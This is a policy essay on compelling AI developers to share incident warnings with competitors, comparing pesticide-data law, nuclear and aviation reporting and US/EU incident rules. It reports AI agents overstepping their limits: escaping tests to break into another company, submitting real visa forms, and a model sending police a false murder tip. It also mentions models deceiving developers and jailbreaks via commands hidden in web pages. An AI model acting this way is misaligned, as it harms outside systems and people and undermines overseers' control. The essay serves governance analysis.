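American pesticide law lets one company benefit from another's data without necessarily seeing it. A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) evidence that it is safe. A later applicant with a similar product can cite that evidence, and the EPA will consider it when deciding on the later application.

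The U.S. Supreme Court described the scheme in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Under amendments that Congress passed in 1978, a company that submits data on a new active ingredient has ten years in which nobody else can rely on the data without its permission. For the next five years, a later applicant can rely on the data by offering to pay. After that, applicants can rely on the data without paying. If the companies can't agree on a price, either can start binding arbitration, which courts review only for fraud or misrepresentation. An owner who refuses to take part loses the right to payment.

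The later applicant only has to offer compensation, and the EPA doesn't wait for the two companies to settle the amount. Under REACH, a dispute over payment can delay access, which would be bad for AI warnings. A law could instead require a developer to send a warning at once and let the companies argue about payment afterwards.

The long period of exclusive use reflects the cost of pesticide research. The trial court found that developing a candidate typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that a company might wait 14 to 22 years for any return. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data at issue. Without some protection, a company could save most of that money by waiting for a rival to do the tests. AI security flaws take less work to find and lose their value sooner. An engineer may find a jailbreak in an afternoon, and information about it would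 be worthless after ten years.

Reliance works because the later applicant needs the regulator's approval and doesn't need to understand the data. Someone repairing a model usually does need to understand the data, so reliance would suit AI mainly where a developer wants to use an expensive test that a competitor has built. A clearing house could run the test on the developer's model and pass on the results. The developer would pay the competitor but wouldn't receive the questions. This would also keep the questions out of the developer's training data, where they would spoil the test.

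### When forced disclosure is a taking

Monsanto sued because it thought the pesticide law let competitors benefit unfairly from its work. It argued that the EPA was taking its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. They are valuable because others can't use them, so a company loses that property once its rivals can use the information.

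The Court decided whether there had been a taking by asking whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the EPA would keep its data secret. That depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Before October 1972, the law contained no explicit promise of secrecy, so later use of data from that period was not a taking. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law barred the EPA from disclosing trade secrets or using them for another applicant without consent. Breaking that promise could be a taking if arbitration didn't cover the loss. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit data anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products, so use of that data under those rules was not a taking.

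The Court also rejected Monsanto's complaint that the law took property for the private benefit of its competitors. Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and bring products to market sooner, and the Court held that this was enough to make the use public. Even where a taking had occurred, Monsanto could seek money from the government but could not stop the EPA from using the data.

A law requiring AI developers to share warnings would therefore be safest if it covered only information produced after it took effect and stated clearly who would receive that information. If a government accepts a developer's report today with an explicit assurance that competitors won't see it, and a later law sends them the same report, the developer would have an argument like Monsanto's for the years 1972 to 1978.

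It is less clear that AI developers receive anything in exchange for disclosing information. Monsanto needed a registration to sell pesticides, but American developers generally don't need a licence to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit that could justify taking part of a farmer's crop, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A judge might decide that a frontier model is more like a dangerous pesticide than like raisins, but lawmakers shouldn't rely on that outcome.

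The risk is small for most of the information developers would have to share under the previous section's proposals. A description of how an agent escaped has little commercial value, so there would be little to compensate. An order to hand over a training method carries much more risk, which is a good reason to compensate developers for any such order.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and they recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's supplier urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached them. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same supplier. The operators also cut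 back the cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted.

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company running a commercial reactor joined. Plants report unusual events to INPO, whose staff analyse the important ones and send the other plants a report with recommendations. The report can name the plant where the event happened. When corrosion ate a large hole in the lid of Davis-Besse's reactor in 2002, INPO put the plant's name in the title of its report.

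INPO also checks whether its members have acted. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants visits each site, watches people work and reviews what the plant has done about earlier recommendations. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but the industry's chief executives hear about one another's results at a yearly meeting. The utilities also own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

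In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why the arrangement held together. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Operators also had financial reasons to cooperate, since federal law makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers. Most also had regional monopolies at the time, so they didn't lose customers by helping another utility.

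INPO needed a regulator's backing because it could not shut down a reactor itself. It knew the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania better than the government did, but its years of criticism had little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe assessment of management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

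Keeping the two bodies separate has advantages. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. An operator is more likely to describe a mistake frankly to a colleague from another plant than to an official who can fine the company.

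That frankness depends on secrecy, which makes the institute hard for outsiders to judge. A campaign group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reports that INPO had voluntarily given the commission, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold them. Peer review can also miss serious problems. Neither INPO's visitors nor the government's inspectors caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse before it had almost eaten through the steel.

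AI developers share some of the conditions that kept INPO together. There are few developers, and a disaster at one would probably bring hostile regulation for all. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, and a developer might gain from an incident that embarrassed a competitor but wasn't a disaster. Competition alone needn't end cooperation, since INPO survived the opening of many American electricity markets in the 1990s and 2000s, but by then the operators had been working together for well over a decade.

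The developers also have no common insurer and, in the United States, no regulator with routine power to shut down a model. A legal duty to join could replace the pressure from insurance. Making executives willing to be graded in front of their rivals would be harder, though they might accept visits from an independent team. The team could check whether a developer had tested each warning and fixed what it found. The Frontier Model Forum's published accounts of its own sharing agreement don't include this information.

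### A government feed of attack warnings

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 under a 2015 law. It is free and voluntary. A participant's computer sends an indicator, such as an internet address that attackers are using, in a standard format. Software checks it for personal information and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. CISA then passes the indicator to other participants' computers. CISA's *How to share Cyber Threat Information through AIS* explains that the agency removes the sender's identity by default.

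*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) gives the number of participants and the volume of material. The volume includes both indicators and defensive measures.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
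| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the change in sharing volume since 2021. Volume fell sharply in 2022 because a federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million items stopped. It recovered in 2024 because a private cybersecurity platform joined and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one for everybody. That platform supplied 83% of the federal collection and 89% of the public one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The total counts items twice if they appear in both collections.

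Participation fell because CISA, according to The Record's report on a 2024 audit, had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supplied data. Some federal agencies were also reluctant to send material to the public collection, or didn't want to spend staff time preparing it for outsiders.

An earlier audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), found that much of the material wasn't very useful. Participants complained that most indicators arrived without enough context to act on. A company might receive an internet address with no explanation of what it had been used for or whether it was still dangerous. Some addresses turned out to be harmless, and blocking them could interrupt legitimate work. The programme was short of staff, and CISA had lost the dashboard it used to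 count indicators. The auditors could not confirm the volume figures for 2019 and 2020, so the peak in the table may not be exact.

These complaints came from interviews with only eight participants. In the 2025 audit, the ten private participants who gave feedback found the service useful, but the auditors had approached 135 organisations. People who had given up on AIS were probably less likely to reply.

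CISA has since acknowledged that it originally put speed first, and that users now care more about context and precision than about volume. In 2022 it began attaching a score to each indicator to show whether other sources supported it. Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

A feed like this would suit a few kinds of AI information. For example, if criminals are using the same payment cards or internet addresses to open accounts with several developers, computers can exchange those details in seconds and block them without a written explanation. An account of how an agent got out of a test environment would not suit a feed, because an engineer has to work out which parts apply to another company's systems.

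A legal duty would stop an AI developer from leaving the programme as that federal agency did, but the programme would still depend on a few sources. If one of six developers found half the flaws and then cut its testing staff, the others would soon receive fewer warnings, even though all six obeyed the law. The clearing house should watch for that, and it would need its own engineers to test warnings and answer questions.

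### Hiding the source in a small group

With 304 participants, AIS could be expected to hide a sender's identity by removing the name. A recipient who guessed at random which of the others had sent an indicator would be right about 0.3% of the time. In a group of six AI developers, a recipient would have only five others to choose from, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

In practice, the recipient would use the warning's details to guess its source. Suppose a warning describes an agent that kept working for three days on a customer's computer, and a recipient thinks this is four times as likely to have happened at one particular competitor as at any of the other four. The chance that this competitor is the source rises from 20% to 50%, because it has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 1 each. If only that competitor sells such an agent, the warning effectively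 identifies it. The timing could also identify it if its service went offline the day before.

The clearing house can make the reporting company harder to identify by removing product names and rewriting the text in a standard style. It can also test a reported jailbreak on every member's model and send out the result as its own finding, so that recipients can't tell who reported the jailbreak and who merely had the same flaw. That works well for a weakness that several models share, but not for an unusual accident at one company. Holding warnings for a month and sending them in batches would hide the timing, but urgent warnings would then arrive too late.

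The clearing house also can't remove every identifying detail without making some reports less useful. The fact that an agent had been working alone for three days may identify the developer, but it may also help another developer prevent the same failure. When a detail is both identifying and useful, the clearing house should keep it.

Wei and Heim distinguish between open, confidential and anonymous reporting systems, according to who has access to the reporter's identity. For AI developers, a confidential system is more realistic than an anonymous one, because the clearing house needs to know the source to ask questions and check the logs. It would leave the developer's name out of routine warnings. Competitors may still work out who sent a warning, so the law has to limit the harm to developers who are identified, for instance by forbidding competitors to use the warning in their advertising.

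Anonymity may help individuals more than companies. An engineer or contractor who reports a failure that managers have ignored works among thousands of colleagues, so removing their name protects them. The clearing house could accept such reports and then ask the company for its own account.

### Who should pay

Chemical and pesticide companies pay for one another's data because producing it is expensive. Similar payments could make sharing AI warnings less of a burden. In the earlier illustration, sharing a flaw left the developer 2 units worse off and each of its five rivals 2 units better off. If each rival paid 0.4 units, the developer would break even and each rival would still be 1.6 units better off. A payment *t* from each of *n* rivals leaves no company worse off if it is at least (*c* − *s*)/*n* and no more than *b*, where *c* is the sharer's cost, *s* its own benefit and *b* each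 rival's gain.

That leaves a wide range, from 0.4 to 2 units in this case, and companies will fight over where the price should fall. A price near the bottom covers the cost of sharing, while one near the top also rewards the developer for finding the flaw and gives it a reason to look for more. The trial judge in Monsanto's case complained that the pesticide law gave arbitrators no guidance on how to calculate fair compensation, although the Supreme Court upheld binding arbitration in another pesticide case in 1985. An AI law could avoid most of these disputes by setting a standard fee based on cost.

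Charging for every warning would be a mistake. Developers might avoid opening warnings they would have to pay for, or claim that the warnings hadn't helped. It would also be strange to pay a company for describing how it let an agent break into someone else's computers. Ordinary warnings should be free, and a yearly charge on developers should fund the clearing house. If the charge rose with revenue, start-ups could afford to belong, whereas equal shares might exclude them.

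Payment makes more sense for something a developer built at real expense and could otherwise keep to itself, such as a large set of test questions or a repair that competitors want to copy. The REACH rules on itemised costs and refunds would help, because a small developer could see what it was buying and would get some of its money back when others joined. If companies disagreed about the price, the clearing house could deliver the material first and send the dispute to arbitration.

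## How a sharing duty changes incident reporting

A warning can be shared only after somebody notices a failure and reports it. Frontier developers already have to report some failures to governments, and a sharing duty would require them to tell competitors about the same events. Companies might then report more, because they would get useful warnings back and because staying silent about a flaw everyone else had found would look suspicious. But they might also put less effort into looking for problems. In October 2026, the US government responded to a company that had looked for them.

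### The forms that Anthropic found

In July 2026 Anthropic began rereading transcripts of its models' tests. It started with cybersecurity tests, in which the model should have had no internet access, and later added tests that deliberately gave the model access. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) that it looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had disclosed that summer. It found none and moved on to milder cases.

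*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department counted 20 incomplete visa applications, 19 from August and one from May, and processed none of them. If PJ Media is right that the August batch dates from 2025, nobody noticed it for more than a year. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes another test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip claiming it had seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives read it.

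On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about its models' use of government systems, and it published its findings the next day. Within hours, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The force called the models' use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent" and warned that the government will not tolerate late notification. But its statement cites no statute, doesn't define an incident and sets no penalty. The force asked companies to inform the government, the owners of affected systems and the public, but didn't mention other developers. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

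Anthropic had these cases to disclose because it reviewed its old transcripts. A competitor that didn't review its own had nothing to disclose and received no rebuke. "Fraudulent" also has a legal meaning, which lawyers at other companies will have noticed.

The Philadelphia tip also shows how little a reporting deadline can do by itself. The model sent it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police were notified nine days after that, on 7 October. A 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have expired on 1 October, and a 15-day deadline on 13 October, so the choice of deadline could have saved at most about a week. Requiring developers to review their test logs within a few days would have saved about two months.

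### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 has four main triggers for incident reporting, summarised by Kodama and Chen. Three involve harm that has already happened: death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk. The statute limits "catastrophic" to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. It can apply even if nobody is hurt, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

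The main deadlines differ widely.

| Rule | What makes a report due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of the four triggers | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident, under a law similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
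| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| White House statement | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" |

The European code is the only one of these that lists cybersecurity breaches separately. Under the code, a company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, then files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports have to explain the root cause and the chain of events. Regular updates followed by a final report would also suit warnings to competitors.

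The attack on Hugging Face was the best-known incident of the year, but California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Agents had broken out of a test and into another company, but nobody was injured. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. GovAI points out that even the European rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

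The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required reporting of a wider range of incidents than the amended act, which is much closer to California's. It covered events such as a model acting without a user's request, the escape of model weights or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

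The widest American definition of an incident comes from voluntary guidance. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A control near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, so the definition would probably cover the visa forms.

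The agencies' definition would not cover most jailbreaks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding commands in a web page. That makes sense for studying what agents do by themselves, but a sharing law that borrowed the definition would leave out the warnings competitors can use most easily. The law would need a separate trigger for safeguards that an attacker has defeated.

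None of these rules requires the receiving authority to warn other developers. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list competitors as recipients. From 2027 the office must also publish an aggregated, anonymized summary each year. Competitors can read it, but a flaw reported in February might not appear there until the following year. The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep developers' trade secrets confidential. The federal practices create channels for reporting to the three agencies that wrote them.

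No authority appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received, so outsiders can't tell how many, if any, the first year of compulsory reporting produced. California's first summary isn't due until 2027, and New York's law has yet to take effect.

A sharing duty would also have to fit these deadlines. Suppose a law gave developers five days to warn competitors about an incident they had 15 days to report to California. Their lawyers would want to settle the official account before anyone else saw a version of it, and would probably delay the warning as long as they could. Sending one short first notice to the government and the clearing house at the same time would avoid the problem. The law should let the developer correct the notice later without treating an honest early mistake as a false statement.

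### When silence pays

Suppose a developer discovers an incident, and reporting it would cost $500,000 in legal work and lost customers. If the developer keeps quiet, the state has a 20% chance of finding out. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is $200,000 and silence is cheaper. A company that cares only about money reports when *pF* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of discovery, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of reporting. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 million for this developer to report.

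Sharing with competitors can raise *p*, the chance that concealment is exposed. If five developers have the same flaw and each has a 40% chance of finding it in a given month, the chance that at least one of any four finds it that month is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. The clearing house would then warn the fifth company and ask what it knew. If that always exposed concealment, a fine of about $575,000 would be enough to deter it, which is within California's limit. The figures are invented, and companies that use similar tests won't find flaws independently, so the real chance would be lower. Sharing also does little to expose an accident that could only have happened at one company, such as an agent escaping through a badly configured server.

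Finding a flaw in a company's model doesn't prove the company knew about it. Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme modeled this problem for security breaches in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (2016). In their analysis, a regulator audits companies and fines those with unreported breaches, but it can't tell whether a company hid a breach or never noticed it, so companies are fined for ignorance as well as concealment. They found that even under optimistic assumptions about how much reporting reduces losses, it may be difficult to set a fine at which the law does more good than harm. Their result is theoretical, and it concerns reports to authorities rather than to competitors. AI developers may be easier to audit than the companies in their analysis, because a test transcript and a record of who opened it can show what information the company had.

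Fining only the companies that knew about a failure would reward developers for not looking. Suppose rereading a month of transcripts costs a developer 5 units and has a 10% chance of revealing a serious failure. Finding the failure early saves the developer 80 units, and reporting it to the government costs 20. The search is worth 0.1 × (80 − 20) = 6 units, more than it costs, so the developer does it. If a new duty to warn competitors adds another 20 units per failure, the search is worth only 4, and the developer stops looking. The developer has broken no reporting rule, but the government and competitors now know less than before.

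Receiving warnings from others doesn't solve this, because the developer receives them whether or not it searches. Access to the warnings could depend on testing, as suggested earlier for companies that have no flaws to share. The law could also require the search, and Illinois's annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, could check whether companies had done it. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to have outside auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to set up a committee to oversee their internal teams, which would meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The accord isn't binding, but these auditors could start by asking how many transcripts nobody has read.

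Companies can also find a problem and decide that it falls below the reporting threshold. California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception is reasonable, because otherwise developers would have to file a report whenever a routine safety test succeeded in provoking it. But the developer usually decides afterwards what a test was for. If a model deceives its supervisors during an ordinary coding exercise, someone may be tempted to describe the exercise as a deception test. Developers should record the purpose of a test before running it.

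### Lawyers and the written record

A competitor reading a good incident report learns what failed, when the reporting company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew would want the same facts. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has reason to write as little as possible.

Fear of litigation can stop a company from sharing the lessons of an incident with its own staff, let alone its competitors. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, documents this in computer security through interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. Lawyers often ran the investigations, because American law protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer. To keep that protection, some told the technical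 investigators not to recommend improvements, or not to write a final report at all. They also limited which employees could see the findings. The interviews can't establish how common each practice is.

A sharing duty could make developers more guarded about their incident analyses. Showing a legally protected document to an outsider generally ends the protection, so a developer that sent its full analysis to five rivals might also have to give it to plaintiffs. To avoid that, its lawyers would withhold the analysis and send the rivals a one-paragraph summary.

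The law can prevent some of this by stating that a required warning doesn't end protection for the documents behind it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a similar clause for threat information that companies give the federal government. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the act was due to expire in December 2026. A new law could also bar plaintiffs from using the warning itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. People harmed by a model would keep their claims, and the developer would lose little by writing a clear warning.

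### Threats and relief in Washington

In autumn 2026, the federal government gave companies mixed signals about what would happen if they reported incidents. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. If the period runs from that date, it ends on 12 February 2027. The task force gave Emil Michael, a Defense Department under-secretary, the job of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

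On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The task force will target companies engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct", among others, and write guidance on prosecuting such cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A developer deciding whether to tell the White House about a break-in by its agent would want to know whether the White House will pass the report to prosecutors, although nothing in this description of the task force suggests that they will pursue developers who report honestly.

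The message softened a week later, when officials at a meeting on 12 November encouraged government agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyberattacks. Press accounts differ about which companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious security incidents, and that agencies should limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. CNA, which carries Reuters' text, describes help for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

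The last two accounts are consistent, and Geller quotes the task force's reasoning that organisations with protections that were reasonable a short time ago now face a different risk. On that reading, the relief is for victims. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital, regulators would treat the hospital more leniently, and the hospital might describe the attack more openly. The developer, which knows how the agent got out, would have no more reason to disclose it than before. Officials also only encouraged agencies to hold back, which doesn't stop a private lawsuit or bind a state attorney general.

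Developers may also wonder who will read their reports. The NIST centre that helped write the October practices is supposed to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company might hesitate to report its mistakes frankly to a body that could pass the information to political staff, particularly if the company had quarrelled with the administration. A clearing house with its own legal duty of confidentiality would be easier to trust.

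### How aviation got pilots to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no regular way for the warning to reach TWA's pilots.

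The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details, has experts check the reports for hazards, and sends out alerts. It now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

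A pilot who files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds a violation. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation and act on evidence it gets elsewhere. The protection is quite narrow, but it covers the penalties pilots fear most when they admit an ordinary mistake.

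The number of reports doesn't prove that they made flying safer. Pilots choose what to send, and NASA warns against using the totals to estimate how often something happens. The protection also covers individuals, whereas a sharing duty would bind companies. Another FAA programme is a closer model for companies. Under it, an airline that promptly discloses its own violation and fixes the cause can usually avoid a civil penalty. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for employees alone, with separate ones for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and others. They suggest that AI may also need several systems, each with a single purpose.

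Danish air traffic controllers used to report few incidents, partly because a report could lead to prosecution or a newspaper story. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required them to report incidents and made failure to do so punishable. The law also protected controllers who reported within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage or drug use. Reports were confidential, and anyone who breached that confidentiality could be punished. Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, received about 15 reports in the year before the scheme began and about 980 in the first year afterwards.

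Flying in Denmark can't have become 65 times more dangerous in a year, so most of the rise in reports must have come from events that would previously have gone unreported. The comparison is limited because it covers one organisation in one small country, with no similar group that kept the old rules, and the legal change came with an effort to win the controllers' trust. Compulsory reporting and immunity were also introduced together, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. They do show that compulsory reporting need not make people keep quiet if the law also protects them.

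### Which near misses to compel

The Danish result is relevant to the Frontier Model Forum's argument that voluntary channels handle early signs of trouble better than legal duties do. The Forum is right that a law requiring developers to report every early sign wouldn't be useful. An AI agent being tested may try to get past an access restriction thousands of times a night, and reporting each attempt would produce a large number of reports with very little information in them.

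According to CNA, however, when disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI and other developers disclosed many of their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them. GovAI wants lawmakers to extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes pilot safe harbours for candid early reports, and follow-up checks that lessons reach the rest of the industry. GovAI's brief had better evidence than the Forum's of what developers don't report in time, because it appeared four months later and after the attack on Hugging Face.

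Both positions have a point, because "near miss" covers very different events. It is useful to separate them by what prevented the harm. If a test agent tries to reach the internet and the developer's firewall stops it, the safeguard has worked, and the developer can record the attempt and include it in a monthly total. If the agent gets through and does no damage only because the website it reaches has a strong password, the developer's safeguard has failed, and the next website may have a weaker one. A report should be compulsory whenever the developer's controls failed and luck or an outsider prevented the harm.

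The Philadelphia tip would meet this test, since the website's spam filter stopped it rather than anything Anthropic had built. So would the visa forms, which reached a live government system. Neither event was serious, so each report could be one page long and due within 15 days. Competitors would still learn that a model that can't open a practice form may go and find the real one, and they could check for this behavior in an afternoon.

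Some cases will be hard to classify, such as when an agent gets through three of a developer's layers of protection and is stopped by the fourth. Counting that as a success would hide the three failures, but requiring a full report would penalise the company for having a fourth layer. The developer could instead send a short notice if the same layer failed repeatedly, say five times in a month. Reporting should stay voluntary for odd results, suspicions and arguments about what a model might do next year.

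A developer that reports a near miss on time and fixes the cause should be immune from fines for the underlying mistake. It should lose that immunity if it hid facts, acted deliberately or left a known fault in place, and people who suffered actual harm should still be able to sue. The risk is that a careless company could repeatedly avoid fines by reporting every near miss. Aviation's five-year rule is one way to limit this, but for companies it would make more sense to withdraw immunity when a failure recurs after the company claimed to have fixed it.

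### Employees who report by themselves

If managers stay silent about an incident, their staff may be the only other people who know about it. California protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Kodama and Chen explain that since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection when they report breaches of the AI Act.

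These protections are poorly suited to a sharing duty. The Californian clauses wouldn't cover an engineer who warned a competitor's engineer about a flaw, even if the warning prevented an attack. They probably wouldn't cover an engineer who went to a privately run clearing house either, because it isn't a government body. A sharing law should name the clearing house as a lawful recipient and extend the protection to contractors and outside evaluators. It shouldn't protect disclosures made directly to competitors in the same way, since it would be hard to tell a public-spirited warning from an attempt to pass secrets to a future employer.

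Requiring companies to report near misses would also strengthen employees' position. A separate California law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of a state or federal statute. At present, a company that hides a harmless escape may not be breaking any law, so its employees have to argue that the danger was catastrophic. If the law required a report, hiding the escape would be a violation, and an employee could disclose it without proving how much harm the escape could have caused.

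### Signs that companies are holding back

The obvious sign of under-reporting is that outsiders keep finding incidents first. A regulator can roughly estimate how many incidents developers leave out by comparing their reports with what outsiders find. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, researchers independently find 20, and 8 incidents are on both lists. Developers have then reported 40% of the incidents that researchers found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 100 and they left out 60. High-profile incidents are more likely to be on both lists, so the real reporting rate is probably lower than 40%.

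Aviation provides an example of a good reporting rate. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were recorded in the FAA's database. Most reports came through one central system, but some came through at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already filed. An AI clearing house could likewise take reports from cloud companies, evaluators and the owners of systems that agents have entered, and compare them with the developers' own reports.

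The dates in a company's reports also give clues about how it handles incidents. If most reports arrive in the last few hours before the deadline, its lawyers are probably using all the time the law allows. If it always dates incidents from the day its legal department hears of them, it is probably counting the reporting period from too late a date. A long gap between an event and its discovery is harder to interpret, because the company may have ignored its logs or may have just begun to read them properly.

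Minor failures should greatly outnumber serious ones, so a developer that reports two serious failures and no near misses has probably missed or concealed some. A cluster of severity scores just below the reporting threshold would be suspicious for the same reason as in the Massachusetts spill data. The regulator can also compare how many reports companies file per hour of agent work. If one developer reports 30 near misses per million agent-hours and a similar developer reports two, the second may have better safeguards, but an auditor should check by reading a sample of its transcripts.

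Regulators need to be careful how they use a rising total of incident reports. Naviair's jump from about 15 reports to about 980 would have looked like a collapse in safety to anyone unaware of the new law. If politicians or customers treat the developer with the most reports as the most dangerous, companies will soon report fewer incidents. The clearing house can reduce that risk by publishing only industry-wide totals and keeping company figures for the regulator, at least until it knows which companies are actively looking for incidents.

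## Keeping shared information from weakening competition

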